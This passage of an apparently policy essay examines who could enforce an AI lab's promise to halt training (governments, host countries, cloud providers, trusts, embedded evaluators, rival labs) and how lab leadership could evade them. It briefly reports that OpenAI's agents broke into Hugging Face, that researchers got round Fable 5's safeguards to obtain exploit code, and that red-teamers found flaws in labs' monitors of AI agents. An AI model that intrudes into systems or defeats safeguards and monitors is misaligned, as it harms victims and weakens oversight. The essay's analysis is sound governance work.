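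According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something other companies may still do without one. His legal basis was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services.

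Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power already. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

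The technical judgement came from outside the government, from researchers at Amazon who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The commentary *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from Stratechery, notes that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also says that government researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These claims come from the company under restriction, but if they are right, the government acted before it did its careful testing.

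The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. The department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

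A government can evidently stop a model within hours without sending anyone to a data centre, because a large company with American executives, customers and contracts will obey an order it thinks is wrong. Physical control would matter more if the company's leaders were willing to disobey or could hide what they were doing. The June order would have done little to enforce a promise to stop training, since it restricted who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others.

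More importantly, the government was acting on its own concern and its own view of what would settle it, not enforcing a promise Anthropic had made. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recounts that earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The government wanted Anthropic to restrict its models less in the Pentagon dispute and more in the dispute over Fable 5.

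A government agency that held the key might not enforce a lab's promise to pause. If the lab reached its danger threshold while the government was worried about losing a race with China, the agency might approve the run because the White House wanted it to continue. If officials wanted something else from the lab, they might withhold approval from a run that broke no promise. The agency would be independent of the lab's leadership in both cases, but anyone relying on the promise, such as a rival in another country, would also have to trust American policy. A switch that only the US government controlled probably wouldn't reassure a foreign government much.

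Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. A licence written before the dispute, with a named evaluator and a deadline for written reasons, would come much closer to that than an emergency letter does. It wouldn't make the officials neutral, but a court and the public could more easily see when they had departed from the rules.

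### When the data centre is abroad

To find an enforcer that its own government doesn't command, a lab could put covered compute in another country. The host country's police can reach the building, and its courts can issue orders about it. But the home country still has legal power over the company, its executives and many of its staff. If the home country is the United States, it also controls exports of the chips.

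*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the host country and the operator's home country both have a claim. International law gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad (the nationality principle). A data centre in Malaysia with an American operator therefore falls under both Malaysian and American jurisdiction, and the customers' countries may have claims too. Which government gets its way depends on its power to enforce, whether the company cooperates, and any agreements between the states.

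To find out how often this happens, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI. Companies from the host country operated just 11% of the total value. The researchers then took an industry estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the US government has a possible legal claim over

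0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76,

or about 76% of the world's capacity.

This figure is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, and Chinese projects are probably missing from the data. Richardson and colleagues also couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the value. Where they could, American companies operated about 75% of it, and if the unidentified part is similar, the share rises to 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.75), or nearly 89%. Either way, a lab that moved its machines abroad but kept an American cloud company as landlord would still leave most of the daily control with people the US government can give orders to.

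If the host wants to enforce a promise to stop and the home government wants the run to continue, the host's officers can stop it at the site by opening the breakers, whatever an American court says. The home government can then tell the lab to move the work elsewhere. If the site held only a small part of the fleet, the shutdown would just delay the run. The home government could also punish the host by refusing export licences for new chips and spare parts. The host would have trouble replacing them, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they had information on.

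The home government could also keep the host from finding out whether a model had passed the threshold. The June letter to Anthropic covered any transfer of the models to any foreign person. Under an order like that, an American lab would need a licence before letting a foreign regulator's experts test a model. The host could still cut the power, but it would have to decide without the test results. A host that can withhold consent is in a better position, because it can treat missing information as a reason to refuse.

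If instead the home country tries to stop the lab and the host wants to keep it running, the host can protect the building but can't make the lab keep operating there. The home government can order the lab to revoke its staff's access and the encryption keys for its weights, and to stop sending software updates. To keep the machines running after that, the host would have to operate them itself.

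### The British keys to American missiles

Britain held a real veto over the American Thor missiles on its soil from the late 1950s to 1963. The United States had agreed to put 60 of them there, each with a nuclear warhead. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the British government, which the opposition was attacking for its lack of control over American nuclear weapons, asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". By the time the two countries signed the agreement in February 1958, they had worked out a dual-key system that gave Britain some actual physical control.

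A British officer held the key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. The British officer took orders from London and the American officer from American headquarters, so neither government could order the other's officer to turn a key. The agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch, and the keys gave each of them a physical veto.

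Britain had a much weaker arrangement for other American nuclear forces on its territory. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) examines the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, which set out how the two governments would consult before using those forces. A right to be consulted protects the host only if the other side honours it, whereas holding a key lets the host block use even if it is never consulted. A lab faces much the same choice between promising to inform the host government and installing a lock that needs the host's signature.

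The locks had flaws. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then began correcting the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that thinking up ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find the weak points rather than exploit them. If the crews of a nuclear weapon could find such flaws, a lab should expect its engineers to find some in whatever it builds.

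The two vetoes also differed in strength, because the British staffed the sites. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, alongside a British crew. Twigge and Scott think a British crew could perhaps have armed a missile without American consent, but find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have launched one without the British. At a data centre the positions would be reversed, because the lab or its cloud provider would supply nearly all the staff and the host's officer would be the only outsider. To have as strong a veto as Britain had, the host would need its own guards and engineers on the site.

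Part of the arrangement was also weakened for convenience. The original plan was to keep the warheads in storage and fit them only in a crisis. But making a missile ready would then take 57 hours if its warhead was at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The decision to fit the warheads permanently came in May 1960, although the US Secretary of State had been warned in a memorandum that possession of one of the firing keys would then be the only real American control. A lab under competitive pressure might ask its holders for a similar concession, such as approvals signed months ahead so that a run never had to wait.

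Neither government ever tried to launch a Thor, so nobody had to use the veto against a determined ally. The two countries also wanted broadly the same thing from the missiles. The case is good evidence that a host can hold a physical veto for years without the other side withdrawing its equipment, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the host used it.

### The power cut at Incirlik

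In July 2016, Turkey used its control over a foreign facility for reasons unrelated to any agreement about how the facility should operate. American aircraft were flying from Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, to attack the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq. On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. At about 7:30 the next morning, the Turkish authorities cut off the base's commercial electricity, and that day they closed the airspace around it, according to Stars and Stripes' *Power at Incirlik Air Base off for third day* (2016).

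The closure immediately stopped the American flights. Daily Sabah's *Commercial electric power restored at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey* (2016) reports that Turkey feared the plotters had used a tanker aircraft from the base to refuel their planes. Turkey also detained the base's Turkish commander. The flights resumed on 17 July, after the airspace reopened, and the Americans could do little to influence the timing except ask.

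The power cut lasted much longer and had less effect. The base had no commercial electricity from 16 to 22 July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base*, but it ran on generators. Cook (2016), in *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*, said operations hadn't been affected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage* reports that there wasn't enough reserve fuel for the entire base, so less important buildings went without power and some airmen slept in their work areas, the only places with air conditioning.

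It was unclear even at the time why the power stayed off for so long. A Pentagon spokesman who was asked about it on the third day left the explanation to Turkish officials, according to Stars and Stripes' *Incirlik relying on generators to power operations* (2016).

A host that controls only a data centre's grid connection could cut the power and find that the important work continues, as Turkey did. Fuel, food and water still reached the base during the outage. If Turkey had also stopped the fuel lorries, the generators would eventually have run out of fuel.

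For the lab, the greater worry is that a host can close the site during a crisis that has nothing to do with AI. A contract would not have stopped the Turkish government from cutting the power while it was hunting for coup plotters. A lab that gives a host control to back its safety promise has to accept some risk of unrelated shutdowns, though it takes on some of that risk just by building there.

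### What the host would want in return

Countries host data centres mainly for their own benefit. In *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), which discusses states that run their own systems in other countries, the Tony Blair Institute expects hosts to gain investment, demand for cloud services and stronger partnerships. A government that had spent years attracting a lab would be reluctant to close the lab's site over a disputed test result, particularly if other investors were watching. It would be even more reluctant if its hospitals and tax offices ran on the lab's models. The lab might also try to influence the decision by offering to expand the site.

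Pressure from the lab's home country would also discourage enforcement. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes an American rule, issued in January 2025, that sorted countries into three groups by how many advanced chips they could buy. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, but it showed how easily Washington could reward or punish a host. A small country might not want to risk its good relations with Washington to enforce a private company's promise.

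Some hosts might be too willing to act. Frazier argues that governments increasingly see dependence on foreign chips, energy and expertise as a strategic weakness, and want control of these things at home. Such a government would see a large data centre that its police can already enter as a quick way to gain that control. It could seize the machines, or threaten to shut them down unless the lab offered cheaper access, more investment or changes to how its models answered political questions. If the law already let the host shut down the site on safety grounds, it could present that threat as a safety measure.

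The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in mining and oil in the early 1970s and called it the obsolescing bargain. A host offers generous terms to attract a company, but once the company has invested in something it can't move, the host can demand better terms for itself. A data centre fits this description well, except that AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while a mine can produce for decades. A host that seized the chips would need to buy the next generation, and it might not find a supplier willing to sell to it.

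The design can further reduce what officials would gain by seizing the site. If only the lab can unlock the stored weights and the machines lose power in time, officials who take over the building get the hardware but not the model. Chips that need regular licences from abroad would also soon be useless to them. However, whoever issues the licences could then stop the site by withholding them, and if the issuer is in the home country, the government that the lab went abroad to escape could regain power over the site.

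A lab could also limit each pause by the host to three days, as it might for any single holder, with the machines restarting after that unless an evaluator in a third country agreed to an extension. This would prevent the host from using safety as a pretext for prolonged extortion, as long as it obeyed the rule. If it didn't, the lab could claim compensation under any applicable investment treaty, but such cases usually take years.

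States that keep sensitive computers abroad have begun making agreements about the host country's power over them. Estonia keeps backups of essential government data in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. Estonia controls the encryption and access, and Luxembourg guarantees not to interfere. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that broader agreements of this kind set activation thresholds, say who has authority in a crisis, and provide for joint exercises under realistic stress.

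A lab would need its host to promise almost the opposite, that it would interfere if the evaluator certified a breach and otherwise leave the site alone. The recommendations could still be useful. A yearly exercise, for example, would show whether the officers could find the right breakers and whether the machines stopped. But Estonia's agreement is between two governments, and a lab can't sign a treaty. If only the lab and the host signed an agreement, the lab's home government could forbid it to hand over the test results or the keys. The lab would therefore probably need its own government's consent before it could rely on a foreign one to enforce its commitments.

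## Could a cloud provider, a trust, an auditor or a rival lab hold it instead?

Staff depend on the lab for their pay, and the police answer to a government with its own aims. A lab could instead give control to the cloud company that owns its machines, a trust, an auditor or a competing lab. To enforce a promise to stop, the holder would need to learn of a breach in time, be able to halt the machines and be willing to do so. It would also need protection from being replaced by the lab's leadership with someone more agreeable.

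| | Can it stop the machines now? | Would it learn of a breach? | What would it gain or lose by acting? | Can leadership replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes, within minutes | It sees how busy the machines are, but not the test results | It could hurt a huge customer, and perhaps its own investment or a competitor | Slowly, by moving work elsewhere |
| Trust that appoints directors | No | Only if someone at the lab tells it | Little, if the trustees own no shares | Not alone, but stockholders may be able to change the trust |
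| Auditor | No | Probably, with deep enough access | It could lose the lab's cooperation and perhaps its fees | Usually |
| Rival lab | Only if it is also the landlord | It has the expertise, but the lab has reason to hide the evidence | It gains when a competitor stops | Both labs could agree to cancel |

### The company that owns the machines

Cloud companies' contracts usually let them cut off a customer in some circumstances, but Amazon's and Google's standard terms don't cover a customer that breaks its own safety promises. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it decides the customer's use is a security risk, may be unlawful or could expose Amazon to liability. Google's standard terms generally give a customer who breaks the acceptable-use rules 24 hours to fix the violation. Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts, which are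 mostly confidential, so their terms may differ. A lab that wanted its cloud provider to enforce a safety promise would probably have to add a clause that required the provider to suspend it for breaking the promise and protected the provider from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

Amazon has used this power at short notice. In January 2021 it gave the social network Parler about a day's warning before it stopped hosting the site, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. But Anthropic is a far larger customer than Parler was, and Amazon owns part of it. If a cloud company owned 10% of a lab worth a trillion dollars, a halt that cut the lab's value by a fifth would cost the cloud company 20 billion dollars on its stake, even if the lab kept paying its rent.

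Other cloud providers would be tempted to cut the lab off too readily. SpaceX rents machines to Anthropic and competes with it, so it might welcome an excuse to switch them off. The lab would suspect a competitor's motives even when the competitor was right that a breach had occurred, whereas an investor would be likely to ignore the breach.

A cloud company also wouldn't be very good at noticing a breach. It can see electricity use, network traffic and how many chips are busy, which is often enough to tell that a large job is running, but it can't normally tell whether a model has failed a safety test. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to an Israeli military intelligence unit, about seven weeks after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content,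 and acknowledged that the Guardian's reporting drew partly on information Microsoft couldn't access. A cloud company hosting an AI lab would have much the same limits on what it could see.

It therefore seems better for the cloud company to carry out a decision than to make one. Like a site crew, it could disconnect the training cluster whenever it didn't receive a valid approval, regardless of its opinion of the lab. The lab would need the same clause in its contract with every cloud company it rents from, since otherwise its executives could move the training run to one that hadn't agreed to it.

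### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has an outside body with formal power over its leadership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has consulted the trustees on changes to its safety policy and sent them reports on capabilities and safeguards before releasing models.

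Critics doubt that the trustees would use this power against the executives. In its early years the trust was slow to fill the board seats it controlled, and critics complained that its members were part-time and lacked technical expertise in AI. They also worried that the trustees heard about the company mostly from its leadership and would defer to leadership on whom to appoint. Anthropic's defenders answer that leadership's influence over the trustees isn't control, that the trustees do have the right to elect a majority of the board, and that a few months is a reasonable time to look for a good director.

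Anthropic also explained when it announced the trust in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Executives can't abolish the trust by themselves, but they might be able to persuade enough investors that it had become a danger to the company.

Even a trust that used all its powers would have to act through other people to stop a run, and the chips would keep running in the meantime. Suppose the trustees learn that a run has passed the point at which Anthropic promised to stop. They would first have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them. The board would then have to meet, vote and instruct the chief executive, who might argue or refuse. If the board dismissed the chief executive, the engineers would have to decide whom to obey. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023.

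Where executives cooperate, this kind of power can work well. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions and is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that he testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Its requests for more information had delayed others, and he said nobody had pushed back. The details aren't public, so it's hard to say how much the delays hurt OpenAI or whether its executives would have accepted a much longer one.

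If a trust held keys, the trustees could refuse an approval without first persuading the lab's board. In a 5-of-7 scheme, where three refusals stop the machines, a trust with two keys could stop them if one other holder also refused. A trust could also buy the network switches that join the lab's chips into one cluster and lease them to the lab, so that anyone who rewired them would be interfering with the trust's property. Its founding deed could oblige the trustees to refuse once a named evaluator had certified a breach, whereas a staff member with a key might have a right to refuse but no duty to.

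The trust would have to change a good deal to do this job. Part-time trustees can't judge a training run every week, so the trust would need its own technical staff, whom the lab couldn't dismiss. The keys would also be safer in a separate trust that Anthropic's stockholders had no power to amend, because a supermajority could presumably strip the existing trust of the keys along with its other powers.

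### The evaluators who have moved in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

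Later that month, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

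On 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports, and Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. The labs feared that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work.

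On 15 October Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR, an evaluation nonprofit. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

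On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it said supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations. OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, with similar rights to explain the limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded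 Evaluations* (2026).

The choice of topics is probably a bigger problem than the length of the visits for anyone who wants to rely on a promise from OpenAI. The four projects examine questions such as whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI continued a run it had promised to stop, these evaluators might come across the evidence, but it isn't their job to look for it.

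### Seeing a breach and stopping one

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. The arrangement gives METR no power over the machines. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs. METR discloses some of those ties, including a shared research centre that hosts lab employees.

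METR's published reviews show what an evaluator can achieve without such authority. METR examined Anthropic's argument about the danger of a model automating AI research, which appeared in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside criticism therefore seems to have improved the report, but METR did not require Anthropic to change what it was training and had no power to do so.

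Delay makes this limit more serious. Suppose a lab continues a 90-day run past its promised stopping point on day 60. The auditor notices ten days later and spends two weeks settling redactions with the lab. The report comes out on day 84, which leaves outsiders six days to respond. If the breach had happened on day 70, the report would have come out four days after the run ended. Giving the auditor a right to alert a regulator or the public within a day would help a lot, but someone would still have to make the lab stop.

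In the first example, the auditor notices the breach on day 70. If the machines needed a weekly certificate from the auditor, it would stop signing and the run would halt by day 77 at the latest. This also largely answers Gyges's point about revocation. Today, a lab that expels its evaluators loses some goodwill and keeps training, but if the machines needed the evaluators' signature, expelling them would stop the run. As on a staff panel, the remaining holders would have to approve any replacement.

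An auditor might not want this power. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, and employees might be more guarded with someone who could halt their project. An evaluator who could stop a run worth billions would also face pressure from lawyers and investors, and other clients might threaten to stop cooperating. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on any one lab, but a lawsuit from a frontier lab could cost it a large part of that.

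From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But developers will hire the auditors themselves, and a published summary, like a METR report, can't stop a training run.

### Could inspectors make secret training impossible?

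An auditor with no key could still be a strong check on a lab if leadership could not hide a breach. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could ensure this without new technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection" for an agreement between the United States and China, under which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's labs.

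The argument relies on records that labs already keep of the jobs people submit to their clusters, compute use and, often, employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would get read-only access to these records and to code and internal messages. They could also question staff, walk through the data centres and use AI agents to search for anything suspicious. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and involves many people, so to hide one, leadership would have to falsify several kinds of records at once and get everyone involved to give the same account.

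That seems right for large runs at sites the inspectors can enter. The article proposes looking for sites they can't enter by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that labs declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. Governments could compel companies to hand over those records, but a private auditor would need the companies' consent.

Inspectors would also need to make sense of what they collected. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Permanent inspectors would have far more time, but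 a year of a lab's work produces far more material than one incident.

The lab's own monitoring tools may also have vulnerabilities. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that watch for misbehaviour by AI agents. The testers found novel vulnerabilities at both labs. Those systems are meant to catch AI agents rather than dishonest executives, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that inspectors should collect some data with their own equipment.

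Inspection helps least when leadership openly breaks a promise but denies breaking it. If executives decide that an alarming test was flawed, an inspector can read the result and the emails about it but may not be able to prove the executives wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. The lab would need to specify the test and the score in advance as part of its promise, or specify who decides when the result is unclear.

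In the earlier inequality, inspectors raise *p*, the chance that outsiders catch a breach in time, but don't change *q*, the chance that the breach succeeds. Under the proposed treaty, a government could respond to a breach by resuming its own development or restricting exports. A voluntary auditor can only publicize the breach, and whether that deters a lab depends on how much the lab still cares about its reputation.

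### Two labs with keys to each other's machines

Another lab would understand the test results as well as anyone. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) include "shareable execution control" among 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. The term means ways for several parties to share the power to run or stop an AI system. For example, two research institutes might grant each other some control over their systems. Critch and Krueger also list unsafe development races among the conditions that make catastrophe more likely. Reciprocal control could ease such a race, because each lab could stop the other from breaking a promise to slow down.

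To enforce a promise about compute, lab A would hold a key that lab B's machines needed every week, and B would hold one for A's. Neither could replace the other's executives. But each would benefit from the other's setbacks, so A might refuse a legitimate request from B and cite a safety concern as the reason.

The threat of retaliation would sometimes deter this sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of delay to B is worth $300 million to A, and that B responds by stopping A's machines for just as long. In the middle of a training run, an idle week costs A $500 million, so A loses $200 million by sabotaging B. Between runs, an idle week might cost A only $100 million, so A would gain $200 million. The risk of sabotage would therefore be highest just after one of the labs had finished a model.

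Fear of retaliation also discourages honest enforcement. If A refuses to sign because B has broken its promise, B may refuse A's next request out of spite. Both labs might learn that it is easiest to approve everything. That would be tacit collusion, and outsiders who saw the signatures arrive each week would think the promises were being enforced.

A rival lab would do less harm as one of several holders than as the only one. In the earlier 5-of-7 example, 97.4% of proper requests and 2.9% of wrongful ones pass when all seven holders judge independently. If one holder is a rival that always refuses, the lab needs five of the other six to agree, and 88.6% of proper requests pass. If the rival always consents, the lab needs only four of the other six, and 7.0% of wrongful requests pass. Neither figure looks disastrous for one request, but over 13 weekly approvals, a rival that always refused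 would cut the chance of getting every one at the first attempt from 71% to about 21%. The lab would therefore want a quick second vote or a way to suspend a holder who always refused.

Competition law may be the hardest obstacle to having a rival lab hold control. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule agreements to limit output illegal without considering whether they had benefits. Two labs that could veto each other's training might look very much like competitors agreeing to limit output. They would also exchange details of unreleased products, which can help companies coordinate prices and launch dates.

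A safety motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. A lab's lawyers would surely bring up this case.

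The labs could reduce the legal risk by giving the rival less discretion. Each lab would make its own promise, and an independent evaluator would judge whether the lab had kept it. The rival would see only the evaluator's certificate and could withhold its signature only if the certificate reported a breach. This would also limit sabotage, but it would give up the rival's expertise, which was the main reason to involve it. The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't stop customers or other labs from suing under antitrust law, and if they won, they could recover three times their losses.

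## How could leadership get round the arrangement or undo it?

Whether staff or outsiders hold the keys, a lab's leadership could try to do the forbidden work on machines that run without them. It could also persuade the keyholders to cancel the arrangement, get a court to set it aside, or insist that the condition for stopping hasn't been met. Evidence on these routes comes mostly from research on enforcing AI treaties and from company law.

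### Machines outside the scheme

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that locking only some data centres helps much. They compare chips that block rule violations with chips that only keep trustworthy records of their activity. They argue that blocking helps more than recording only if the owner is willing to break the rule openly, and that such an owner would just move its AI development to chips without locks.

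The argument is strongest against a lab that already has plenty of uncovered compute. A lab that had to find new machines would have a harder time, since it can't rent hundreds of thousands of idle chips in a week. Aarne and Petrie also see some value in chips that refuse to pass a model's weights to unapproved machines. With such chips, leadership couldn't move a half-trained model out of the scheme and continue from the last checkpoint, so it would have to start the run again.

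The uncovered part of a lab's compute can also grow without anyone breaking the agreement. If shared control covers 70% of the compute, and the total doubles steadily over a year with nothing new covered, the covered share falls below half in about six months and to 35% by the end of the year. Anthropic added two cloud companies in 2026, and an arrangement signed the year before with Amazon and Google wouldn't have covered the new companies' machines.

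The holders' leverage falls by a larger proportion than the covered share of the fleet does. Suppose the original fleet has 100 units, 70 of them covered, and a training run needs all 100 for 90 days. If the holders stop the covered machines on the first day, the other 30 units need 90 ÷ 0.3 = 300 days to finish the run, assuming ideal scaling. A year later the fleet has doubled and 130 units are uncovered, enough to finish the same run in 69 days. The holders can still slow a run designed to use the whole doubled fleet, but only from 90 days to 138.

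Better algorithms have a similar effect. A common estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of given quality falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a run that would have taken 300 days on the 30 uncovered units takes 100 days a year later, even if the lab buys no more chips. Aarne and Petrie answer a related worry by saying that the same advances help whoever has the most compute, so the frontier advances too. That reduces the commercial reward for training on only the uncovered units while rivals use all their compute. It's less reassuring if the promise was about a fixed level of danger, because a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous when it is a year behind the frontier.

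A lab could therefore define covered compute by a rule instead of a list of sites. For instance, the contract could cover every AI chip that the lab or its affiliates own, rent or direct, and require any new landlord to sign before the first machine is switched on. The lab might want an exception for small experiments. If a training run takes 90 days on the full fleet, limiting the exception to 25% of the fleet (90 ÷ 360) would make the same run take at least 360 days on uncovered machines. The holders would have to recalculate the limit as algorithms improved.

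### What a lab could hide

The holders can enforce a rule covering all of the lab's compute only on the machines they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. It concludes that watching known chips and tracking new ones should remain feasible as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, but that finding hidden machines will probably become impractical first.

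Satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. If someone deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records can help account for chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

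Going by these numbers, leadership would probably struggle to do a lab's largest runs at a hidden site. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 8% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, so a run that needed the whole fleet for 90 days would take almost three years there. A hidden site is a greater danger if leadership wants to run or modify an existing model, which can take far less compute.

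Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether a developer could avoid large sites altogether. New training methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and exchange compressed updates over ordinary internet connections. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and assumed that no site had more computing power than 16 H100s, the strictest reporting limit anyone has proposed. Thresholds for AI models usually count the individual calculations, or FLOP, that go into training. He estimated what the hardware would cost to pass three of them:

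| Training compute | Where the threshold comes from | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
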